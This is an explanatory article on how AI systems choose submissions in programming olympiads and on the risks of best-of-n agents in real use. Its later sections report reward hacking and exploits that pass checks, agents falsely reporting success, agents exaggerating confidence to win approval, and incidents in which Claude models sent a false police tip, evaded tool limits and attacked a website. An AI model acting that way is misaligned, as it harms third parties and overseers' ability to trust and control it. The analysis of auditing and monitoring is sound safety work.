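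Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. They see the subtask results after each submission, and only their best result on each subtask counts, according to *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026). The score for a problem is therefore

score = Σ (best result on subtask t in any submission), summed over the subtasks t.

Suppose a problem has subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points. One program is correct but slow and earns 20 points. Another handles only the special kind of input in the second subtask and earns 30. Submitting both earns 50 points, although neither solves the whole problem. A good set of 50 submissions therefore contains programs that succeed on different subtasks.

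### OpenAI's hand-built selection

In 2024, OpenAI ran a system called o1-ioi on the olympiad's problems, with the same time and submission limits as the contestants. It was a version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with extra training on programming. The company's report, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes how the system chose its submissions:

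1. It treated each subtask as a separate problem and sampled 10,000 programs for it.
2. The model wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and validators that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, and collected 256 inputs per subtask.
3. Programs that gave the same outputs on all 256 inputs formed a cluster.
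4. The system scored each program with a learned scoring function and took points off for failing the public examples or producing errors on the generated inputs. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it.
5. The system took the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and submitted the best program from the best cluster. It stopped working on a subtask once a program had earned full marks.

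The penalty makes sense because a failed submission is evidence against the whole cluster. Suppose one cluster has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 20% chance. A program from the right cluster passes 90% of the time and fails the other 10% because it is too slow. If a program from the first cluster fails, that cluster's chance of being right drops to 13%, and the second's rises to 43%. OpenAI set the size of the penalties by simulating submissions on problems from earlier olympiads.

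Once the system had solved an easy subtask, it also used the accepted program as a visible check on programs for harder versions of the same subtask. It discarded any that disagreed with the accepted program on the easy inputs.

o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile and, according to The Decoder, just short of a bronze medal. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection at all, the system would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The selection rule therefore gained 57 of the 206 points that lay between random choice and the relaxed limit.

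On Codeforces, most of the benefit of selection came from its simplest step, rejecting programs that failed the public tests. This step raised o1-ioi's estimated rating from 1807 with no selection to 2092, and the full procedure raised it to 2214.

### Fifty long answers from o3

OpenAI later tried the same 2024 problems with o3, a stronger reasoning model. For each problem, without splitting it into subtasks, OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 that took the most computing to produce, which were roughly those with the longest reasoning. It did not use clustering or generated tests. o3 scored 395.64.

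OpenAI concluded that o3 no longer needed the hand-built procedure. The result partly supports this, because o3 with 50 submissions beat o1-ioi with 10,000. Even a much better way of choosing among o1-ioi's programs would probably not have brought it level with o3.

But the report does not give o3's score with 50 random submissions or with clustering, so it does not show how much the length rule contributed or how much a better rule would have added. o3 also did part of the old procedure itself while reasoning. It often wrote a slow, simple solution and compared its outputs with those of the fast one, so many wrong programs probably never reached the pool.

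OpenAI also used selection in its Codeforces tests, where a learned scoring function chose ten submissions from o3's 1,162 samples per problem. Selection still mattered a great deal on problems that o3 could only rarely solve. According to the report's counts of correct samples, 14 problems had between 1 and 25 correct programs in the pool. Ten random submissions per problem would have solved about one of these 14, while the ten that the scoring function ranked highest solved eight.

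### A tournament between clusters

*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes GenCluster, a method with which NVIDIA researchers returned to elaborate selection. They drew up to 5,000 programs per subtask from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. They clustered the programs by their outputs on 100 generated inputs, much as o1-ioi had done, but used a new ranking method.

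GenCluster picks the program with the longest reasoning to represent each cluster. Each representative plays ten matches against representatives of randomly chosen clusters. In each match, a language model reads the problem and both programs, reasons about them and picks the one it judges better. The method varies which program comes first, because such judges can favour a program for its position. It ranks the clusters by wins and submits programs from the top ones, again starting with the hardest subtask and moving on once a subtask is solved.

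Samadi and colleagues compared this with other rules on the IOI 2025 problems, using the same 5,000 programs per subtask and the limit of 50 submissions per problem:

| How the system chose its submissions | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no clusters | 277 |
| Largest clusters | 300 |
| Random programs | 300 |
| Clusters whose outputs were the most common | 314 |
| Tournament with a random representative for each cluster | 406 |
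| Tournament, ranked by the judge's average score | 441 |
| Tournament, ranked by wins | 447 |

Choosing clusters by size did no better than chance, probably because programs that shared a mistake often outnumbered the correct ones on these hard subtasks. The tournament doesn't depend on cluster size, so a small correct cluster can still win.

The length rule behind o3's score did worse than random choice here. Long reasoning can mean either careful work or confusion, and how often it means each may differ between models. But choosing each cluster's representative by length instead of at random raised the score by 40 points.

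The score of 447 comes from a single run, so its six-point lead over ranking by average score could easily be luck. Samadi and colleagues also tested their variants on the same six problems that supply the main result, which may slightly inflate the best variant's score. This uncertainty matters for the medal, since the gold threshold was 438.3, but it hardly affects the comparison with cluster size, which the tournament beat by 147 points.

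The tournament used about 7.3 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), as many as it took to generate all the programs. Using those tokens to generate more programs would not have improved the random rule's results.

### Why the gap grew with the pool

GenCluster scored 332 with 50 programs per subtask and 447 with 5,000. The score with unlimited submissions rose faster, so the gap between it and GenCluster's score was modest for small pools and widened as the pools grew.

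Hard subtasks explain why. Suppose one program in a thousand solves a subtask. A system that can submit everything would solve the subtask 5% of the time with a pool of 50 programs and 99% of the time with a pool of 5,000. A system limited to 50 submissions has to pick at least one of the about five correct programs from the pool of 5,000.

The 2025 problems had 39 subtasks, so the limit of 300 submissions allowed an average of between seven and eight per subtask. Samadi and colleagues report that the best program was in one of the top 50 clusters for 35 of the 39 subtasks. That is a good ranking, but a system can't submit 50 programs for every subtask.

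### What OpenAI disclosed in 2025

OpenAI's system scored 533.29 on the 2025 olympiad, which would have placed it sixth among the contestants. The company used several general-purpose reasoning models and trained none of them for the contest. The Decoder describes the process for choosing which of their solutions to submit as much lighter than in 2024.

The world finals of the ICPC, the university contest, took place a month later. Its rules are harsher than the olympiad's. A problem counts only if a program passes every hidden test. Total time breaks ties, and each wrong submission on a problem that a team eventually solves adds 20 minutes to it. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026) notes that this discourages careless trial and error.

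OpenAI solved all 12 problems. The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad, who said that the first submission was correct on 11 of them and that the hardest took nine submissions. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model generated the solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. OpenAI did not say how many candidates the models wrote or how the experimental model chose among them. Samadi and colleagues complain that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed few details of the systems they used at that contest. If most of the candidates were correct, choosing well may have been easy on the 11 problems solved with the first submission.

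*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes in more detail how a much smaller NVIDIA model did on the same problems. The system generated up to 1,000 programs per problem, filtered them and submitted those that remained. It solved ten problems, eight of them within 100 submissions. A hundred wrong submissions would add more than 33 hours of penalties in a five-hour contest, so this result is closer to pass@k than to what a team could sensibly do.

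### Learning from the subtask scores

o1-ioi and GenCluster wrote all their programs before submitting any. The verdicts changed which program they sent next, but never what the programs contained. A system can instead show the verdicts to the model and ask for better programs.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) did this on IOI 2025 with a 14-billion-parameter model and one submission per round. In each round, the model wrote 20 programs for each subtask. The system dropped those that failed the examples and submitted one of the rest. The next prompt included up to five recent failures with their verdicts, a limit meant to keep the model from fixating on them. When the system solved one subtask, it added the solution to the prompts for the others.

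This scored 343 points, enough for a silver medal. It did best on *Triples*, a problem that gives partial marks for better constructions. It earned 90 points there, while OpenAI's far stronger system earned 75.

GenCorrect, which Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, makes fewer but larger rounds. It has five rounds with ten submissions each, which uses up the limit of 50. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for the whole problem, and the system picks ten that differ from one another. It starts with one program and repeatedly adds the program c that maximizes

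min over the chosen programs z of [1 − sim(c, z)],

where sim measures how much of their code two programs share. Suppose the system has chosen two programs so far. One candidate has similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to them, so its smallest distance is 0.1. Another has similarities of 0.5 and 0.6, so its smallest distance is 0.4, and the system prefers it. The ten choices become the centres of ten groups, and the system submits one program from each group.

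This rule does little to find the programs most likely to be correct. To choose within a group, the system checks whether a program compiles, looks complete and is reasonably long, but doesn't run it on any tests. The rule also compares code rather than outputs, so two of the ten can behave identically.

After each round, the system records the best score so far on every subtask. The next prompt contains these scores and a few earlier programs, including one that addresses the largest remaining gap. It instructs the model to choose one unsolved subtask and lets it draw ideas from the earlier programs or ignore them.

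Ficek and colleagues tested GenCorrect on IOI 2025 with two models that they had trained further on programming problems, Nano-CC with 30 billion parameters and Ultra-CC with 550 billion:

| Model | After round 1 (10 submissions) | After round 5 (50 submissions) | One batch of 200, all submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-CC | 361 | 468 | 461 |
| Ultra-CC | 344 | 502 | 505 |

The four later rounds added an average of 27 points each for Nano-CC and 40 for Ultra-CC. Ultra-CC passed the gold threshold after the third round and Nano-CC after the fourth.

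The first-round scores show that the selection rule is weak by itself. Ultra-CC's 200 programs would have scored 505 points if all had been submitted, but the ten it chose scored only 344, less than Nano-CC scored from a poorer pool. By the end, 50 submissions had scored about as much as submitting a whole batch of 200. Feedback probably accounts for much of that recovery, but the later rounds also added 800 new programs and 40 more submissions. Isolating the effect of feedback would require a comparison with 50 submissions chosen from 1,000 programs written without feedback.

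GenCorrect stopped improving sooner on the 2025 ICPC problems. Nano-CC went from 8.6 solved problems to 9.4 and began to level off after the third round. Ultra-CC went from 9.0 to 9.6 in two rounds, then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that this is because a pass-or-fail verdict gives the model less information than subtask scores do. That is plausible, but the remaining problems may also have been too hard for the models with any kind of feedback.

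### The live test in 2026

The 2026 olympiad took place in Tashkent in August. Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reports that nearly 400 contestants took part and that Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points. Ultra-CC attempted the problems during the contest, before they were public. Like the contestants, it had five hours per day, no internet access, 50 submissions per problem and at most one submission per minute. It scored 535.4, above the gold threshold of 361.12.

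According to Ficek and colleagues, no AI system had previously outscored the best human on an IOI problem set. The run was unofficial, and the organizers did not supervise it. It followed the same time and submission limits as the human contestants but had more computing power, using up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors at once.

The team made two changes for the live run that affected selection. First, it compressed the model to run 3.7 times as fast, so that it could generate more programs in the time allowed. This lowered the average score of a single program on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points. Second, the team increased the number of candidates in the last round from 200 to 1,000 and changed the selection rule. The model wrote test inputs and a scoring script based on the subtasks, and the system submitted the ten programs that the script ranked highest.

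Changing the rule for the last round makes sense. In the first four rounds, a failed submission can still improve the next set of programs, which is a reason to try ten different ideas. After the last round there is no next set to improve, so its ten submissions can help only by scoring points.

These changes may not have raised the score. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the ordinary five-round version five times. Its scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and the live score falls inside that range. The average is above the best human score, but the worst run is slightly below it.

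### Developing on one year and testing on the next

The team used the 2025 problems to choose the training data, the compression settings and other details of the live system. Because of the winner's curse, the 2025 scores are probably somewhat too high. The team had not seen the 2026 problems, so those problems could not have influenced any of these choices, and their solutions could not have been in the model's training data.

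OpenAI's 2024 entry had the same protection, since the company tuned the penalties on earlier years and then ran the system live. Its o3 result is slightly weaker evidence because OpenAI ran the model on the 2024 problems after the contest, relying instead on its training cut-off and a search for leaked problems.

Luck still affects the score in a live test, and six problems are a small sample. The repeated runs show how much the score varies on the same problems, but not how much it would vary on others. Scores from different years are also hard to compare. The gold threshold fell by 77 points between 2025 and 2026, so contestants apparently found the 2026 problems harder, yet Ultra-CC scored higher on them.

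### Submissions as queries

AlphaCode's ten submissions were all attempts at a final answer. GenCorrect also uses submissions to get information from the grader, and this changes which programs are worth sending. A program with little chance of full marks can be a good early submission if its subtask scores would show which approach works. Such submissions carry little risk at the olympiad, because a bad one uses up one of the 50 but never lowers the score.

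A system can also get feedback without using up a submission. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model called Arbiter to review programs. Without access to the hidden tests, Arbiter reads the problem and one program, runs its own tests, and predicts whether the program is correct. If it finds a fault, it describes the fault and writes an input that should expose it.

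Arbiter guided gpt-oss-120b on the 2026 olympiad. The model wrote 50 programs for each subtask or group of subtasks and revised each one up to five times, stopping when Arbiter accepted it. The system submitted programs only after these revisions were finished. Its expected score was 240 without revision, 357 after one round of revision and 385 after four, which is above the gold threshold.

For comparison, Deng and colleagues had the same model revise its programs using the official verdicts. Each verdict used up a submission, so the system was limited to ten starting programs per problem with five submissions each. Its expected score was 335 points. The official verdicts also included no explanation. In a manual review of Arbiter's reports on other contest problems, 82% of its correct bug reports identified the cause and 54% also described the correct behaviour.

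The 50-point difference doesn't show that a local reviewer gives better feedback than the grader, because the Arbiter version began with at least five times as many programs and the two versions used different amounts of computing. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the opposite on IOI 2025, where feedback from a human judge improved programs more than feedback from a language model. Arbiter may do better than that model because it had special training and could run code. Ultra-CC's much higher score doesn't show which feedback is better either, since it comes from a different and much larger model. A fair test would give both kinds of feedback to the same model, with the same starting programs and amount of computing.

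## Using best-of-n agents when no grader follows

At the informatics olympiad, a bad submission never lowers the score. Outside contests, a company may merge an agent's patch into its product, send the agent's reply to a customer or let the agent change a booking. No grader then judges the result, and a wrong patch can lose data or open a security hole before anyone notices.

Pass@k ignores failed runs, so it overstates how useful an agent is when no grader follows. A user who receives one output needs that output to be correct, and a company serving thousands of customers needs the agent to work nearly every time.

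### One release, or every run

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced *pass^k* ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. If c of n recorded runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

the share of all k-sized subsets of the runs that contain no failure.

Suppose each run is correct 70% of the time, independently of the others, and a visible check accepts every correct run and half of the wrong ones. With five runs, the measures are:

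| Measure | What has to happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@5 | At least one of the five runs is correct | 99.8% |
| Success of the released output | The first run that passes the check is correct | 82% |
| Pass^5 | All five runs are correct | 17% |

Selection improves reliability here. If five customers each receive an output chosen this way, all five are correct 38% of the time, compared with 17% if each receives the output of a single unchecked run.

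Estimates of pass^k from a few runs of one task are very noisy. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, for which the formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%. The paper interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the true success rate is 80% and the runs are independent, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The formula is right on average, but it would have given 20% for 9 successes in 10 trials and 100% for 10.

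The average pass^k over many tasks also depends on how failures are spread across them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that if runs are independent and equally likely to succeed, pass^k is the single-run success rate to the power k. But an agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^k of 70% for every k.

Real agents fall between these cases. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on τ-bench's retail tasks, but it succeeded in all eight runs on only 25% of the tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran newer models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. A run counted as correct only if it left the company's records in the right state, with no missing or extra changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and had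 a pass^20 of 47.5%. Kimi-K3 trailed it by 9 points on single runs, at 57.4%, but by 30 points on pass^20, at 17.6%.

The measures differ widely for Qwen3.8-27B, which succeeded at least once in 20 runs on 89% of the tasks, in 52% of single runs, and in all 20 runs on 11% of the tasks. A good selection rule could help a great deal on the 78% of tasks where it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. But choosing among 20 finished runs requires 20 separate copies of the company's records, since otherwise the agent might issue the same refund several times. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), which tests agents on industrial maintenance, uses pass^k because random retries are impractical there.

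The final message is a poor basis for choosing among these runs, because agents sometimes reported success after making a wrong change to the records. Wrong changes were the main fault in about a tenth of failures, averaged across models. These failures made up 22% of all runs for o3-pro, but less than 1% for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The true shares of runs with wrong changes may be higher, because the analysis assigned each failure to only one category.

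### How rare exploits become common among releases

Suppose 1% of an agent's runs pass a check honestly, 0.1% pass by exploiting it, and the rest fail. If the system keeps generating runs until one passes, the share of its releases that are exploits is

exploit share = e / (h + e) = 0.1% / 1.1% ≈ 9%,

where h is the chance of an honest pass and e is the chance of an exploit. Only one run in a thousand exploits the check, but the check removes nearly all the honest failures and leaves every exploit. The system needs 91 runs on average for each release.

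With a limit of N runs per task, the results are:

| Runs allowed (N) | Tasks with an honest release | Tasks with an exploit released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 60.8% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 90.9% | 9.1% |

The exploit share of releases is 9% in every row, but it changes with the difficulty of the task. If honest passes become ten times rarer and exploits stay as common, half of the releases are exploits. If the task is impossible, every release is an exploit.

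A system that ranks runs by score can do worse than one that takes the first run that passes. If exploits always outscore honest solutions, the ranking system releases an exploit whenever the pool contains one, which happens 63% of the time with 1,000 runs. In SpecBench, for example, the search method ranked a stored table of answers above a real compiler.

The calculation assumes that h and e stay fixed, but training can change them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that when models are trained on the verdicts of an imperfect check, the acceptance rate and the exploit share can rise together. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the exploit share rises from 10% to 30%, the share of all outputs that pass honestly falls from 45% to 42%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites a study in which training a model against a language-model judge inflated its scores, and best-of-n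 selection produced the same inflation without training.

Exploits may be much rarer than in this example. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, counted 17 cases of reward hacking among 2,300 passing attempts, or 0.7%, and found no increase under best-of-n. Their system chose among single actions rather than finished runs, based on a model's judgment of real progress and not on whether a test passed. The BaitBench agents, which had an easy shortcut and a score to raise, used the shortcut in more than half of their runs. The share of exploits therefore has to be measured for each task and check.

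### A check that plays no part in the choice

In the running example, 10 correct and 50 wrong programs pass the example tests. Suppose a second check accepts all the correct programs and 10% of the wrong ones. That leaves 10 correct and 5 wrong, so the chance that a randomly chosen program is correct rises from one in six to two in three. In the exploit example, a second check that catches 90% of exploits would cut their share of releases from 9% to 1%.

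The second check can instead measure how well the first one works. Applied to all 60 survivors, it accepts 15, or 25%. If P is the true share of correct survivors, the check should accept

P + 0.1 × (1 − P)

of them. Setting this equal to 25% gives P = 1/6, the right answer.

This stops working once the system resamples until a candidate passes both checks. Every release then passes the second check, so the same calculation gives P = 100%, although a third of the releases are wrong. The second check still improves the choice, but it can no longer measure the error. A third check with the same accuracy and independent mistakes would accept 70% of the releases, which gives the correct P of two thirds.

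The numbers also hold only if the second check catches 90% of the mistakes that got past the first. If both checks come from the same model and all 50 wrong programs result from the same misreading, the second may accept all of them. If the agent sees why the second check rejected its program, it can fit the program to that check too.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the value of a separate measurement in training. When GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training, its scores rose sharply, but the scores from a separate panel of models rose much less and then levelled off. Without the panel, the sharp rise would have looked like real progress. Scores from GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel more often to begin with (92% against 76–82%), stayed close to the panel's.

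### Several attempts in coding products

OpenAI's coding agent Codex can work on many tasks in parallel, each in an isolated cloud environment with a copy of the user's code. *Introducing Codex* also states that OpenAI trained the agent's first model to run tests repeatedly until they pass. Codex users therefore often receive work that the agent has already selected using the visible tests.

Codex later gained a best-of-n feature, which produces several responses to one task and lets the user pick one, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted in *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. The feature allows one to four attempts, according to the blog post *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (2026). *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026) explains that each attempt starts from the same copy of the code in its own container, and that the user compares the changes and applies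 one. The software company Coder recommends starting with three or five attempts in its own product and warns that larger batches cost more and take longer.

These pools are tiny compared with AlphaCode's million programs, which limits how strongly selection can favour a flawed patch. Benchmark results may come from selecting the best of several runs. Bhandari and colleagues describe work by Kwok and colleagues that generates several complete runs per task on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, has a language model score each finished run against a rubric, and selects the best. A customer who runs the agent once should expect a success rate closer to its pass@1 than to its best-of-n result.

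Choosing among whole runs is also hard on a user's own computer, because every run would change the same machine. Bhandari and colleagues instead had one model propose four or eight actions at each step and a second model choose which one to run. This raised success on Terminal-Bench by 5–10%, while two proposals per step did little better than one. The method should help if, in the situations the agent reaches, the chosen actions are on average at least as good as the first model's usual ones. The choosing models were much stronger than the proposing models, solving 82% and 88% of the tasks by themselves compared with 47% and 73%, so the test doesn't show how well a model can choose among its own actions.

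### The reviewer as a grader

A developer who reads patches before merging one is a grader who can check only a few and sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose 10 of the 60 surviving patches are correct, and the developer reads the 60 in random order until one looks right. If the developer accepts every correct patch and one in five wrong ones, 10 correct and 10 wrong patches would pass, so the merged patch is wrong half the time, after about three readings. If the second check first cuts the pool to 10 correct and 5 wrong patches, and the developer's mistakes are independent of it, only one merged patch in 11 is wrong.

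A reviewer who reads candidates until one looks right becomes part of the selection rule. The rule then favours whatever persuades the reviewer, including a neat explanation of a patch that doesn't work. The reviewer's approval therefore can't measure the error rate, for the same reason that the second check couldn't.

Comparing several long patches is tiring, so people may delegate it. In *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team*, a user describes requesting four versions of each change, pasting them into GPT-5 and asking which best matches the original request. This saves time, but it replaces human review with a model that may miss the same mistakes as the coding agent.

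### What the safeguards cost

Capping N is the easiest safeguard. In the exploit example, going from 100 runs to 10 cuts the share of tasks with a released exploit from 6.1% to 1.0%, but it also cuts the share solved honestly from 61% to 9.5%. The cap doesn't lower the exploit share on any single task, but it can lower it across a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The right cap depends on how much harm a wrong release would do, and finding it with the hedging methods for learned scores requires true ratings.

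A system can also abstain, which means releasing nothing when the evidence is weak. A system that samples until something passes never does this. Abstaining leaves tasks for people to finish, and it only works if the measure of confidence is honest. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) analyse an agent that reports its confidence and may act alone only if a supervisor's rule approves. The agent's payoff is

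payoff = −w_C(r − p)² + w_A × q(r) × R.

Here p is the true chance of success, r is the reported confidence, q(r) is the chance of approval, R is the reward for the task, and w_C and w_A are the weights on accurate reporting and on acting alone. Suppose the rule approves reports of 80% or more and the true chance is 60%. By reporting 80%, the agent loses 0.04 × w_C for inaccuracy and gains w_A × R from approval, so it benefits from exaggerating whenever the gain is larger than the loss. All five of their predictions held in a best-of-n experiment with 540 configurations. One remedy they identify is to separate roles, for example by getting the confidence estimate from a scorer that gains nothing from approval.

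Some agents may also be poor at recognizing when to change course, and more samples can't fix that. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents correctly decide to continue, divert or stop during a data analysis. On the 18 tasks where the right decision was to divert, GLM-5.3-Flash never got everything right in any of three attempts.

Measuring the error at the deployed N requires auditing the outputs the full system releases, not single runs. In the exploit example, an auditor would need to inspect about 3,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit, but only 32 released outputs. Testing single runs would measure only the 0.1% exploit rate among runs, not the 9% rate among released outputs. The audit takes a lot of work when a person has to establish each true verdict, and its findings must not influence the choice of the outputs it measures. If auditors find no errors in 300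 randomly chosen releases, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies how to choose which answers to audit during training when audits are limited. A strong check examines some of the answers that a weak check accepted. One of the rules the paper compares starts with the tasks that have the fewest accepted answers. The exploit-share formula gives a reason to try this, since a low pass rate suggests that honest passes are rare. The paper assumes that the strong check's mistakes don't depend on the model, but this assumption becomes less safe as training adapts the model to that check.

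Sometimes nobody can check a whole answer cheaply, but parts of it are easy to check. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, spend a limited budget on such parts. Several candidate answers about a medical image may assert that a finding is present while others deny it. Checking that one claim raises the scores of one group and lowers those of the other. The rule for a candidate's score s is

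log-odds of new s = log-odds of old s ± log-odds of κ,

with a plus if the result supports the candidate and a minus if it contradicts it. The log-odds of x is log(x/(1 − x)), and κ measures how well such checks have separated good candidates from bad ones. With κ = 0.8, a supported candidate rises from 0.40 to 0.73 and a contradicted one falls from 0.50 to 0.20, which reverses their order. With κ = 0.5, the check changes nothing.

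In the best case, checking single claims takes far fewer checks. If 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six checks of single claims identify the right candidate, while checking whole candidates takes 60 checks to exceed 95% success. Real pools are rarely so orderly. A claim on which all the leading candidates agree isn't worth checking, because the result won't change the choice. In tests on four sets of medical questions with 16 candidates each, partial checks improved some choices but not all. Between 17.9% and 38.5% of the pools had no correct answer.

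Keeping the rejected runs takes storage and reviewers' time, but it preserves evidence missing from the released output. In the exploit example, the system discards about 90 runs for every release. Reviewers can use them to see how often the agent tried to cheat and failed, and which mistakes the check catches.

### A discarded run has already acted

Rejecting a run doesn't undo what the agent did during it. If each run has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action on an outside system, a hundred runs have a 9.5% chance of at least one such action, even if the selection rule is perfect.

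Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past a tool's limits. Many of the cases come from test runs whose outputs nobody intended to use, though the report isn't about best-of-n.

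In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a false tip that it might have seen someone matching the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive but didn't rule out sending forms. The model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic found it on September 28. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it in October and found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them.

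Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The low impact of these cases is weak evidence about agents that handle payments or medical records, where a single extra action can have a greater impact.

Isolation limits this harm better than selection does. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation states that the agent runs without network access by default. On a user's computer, a sandbox usually restricts it to the current project, and an approval policy determines when it must ask before acting. A patch written under these limits is easy to discard. An agent booking a flight needs outside access, so a safer design lets it plan several bookings on copies of the data and carry out only one.

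Sandboxes can also fail. In incidents Anthropic reported earlier, a configuration error connected Claude to the open internet, although its instructions described a simulation without access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Keeping only the best of those runs would not have undone the other three attacks. Stored transcripts made it possible to find the incidents later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more direct safeguard, a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

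### Less selection with stronger models

A stronger model needs fewer runs, which weakens most of these concerns. If 90% of runs pass honestly and 0.1% exploit the check, the system averages 1.1 runs per release, and only about one release in 900 is an exploit. Fewer runs also mean fewer side effects. Models can improve quickly. On the 507 business tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 32.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 66.5%.

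But newer models aren't always more reliable. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 58.3%. Even Claude Opus 5 failed a third of the time, so a company that wants dependable results still has a reason to generate several runs and choose one. On harder tasks, where honest passes fall back to 1% of runs and exploits stay at 0.1%, exploits again make up 9% of passes.

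Rarer errors are also harder to measure. To have a 95% chance of finding an exploit, an auditor would have to inspect about 2,700 releases if one in 900 is an exploit, compared with 32 if 9% are.
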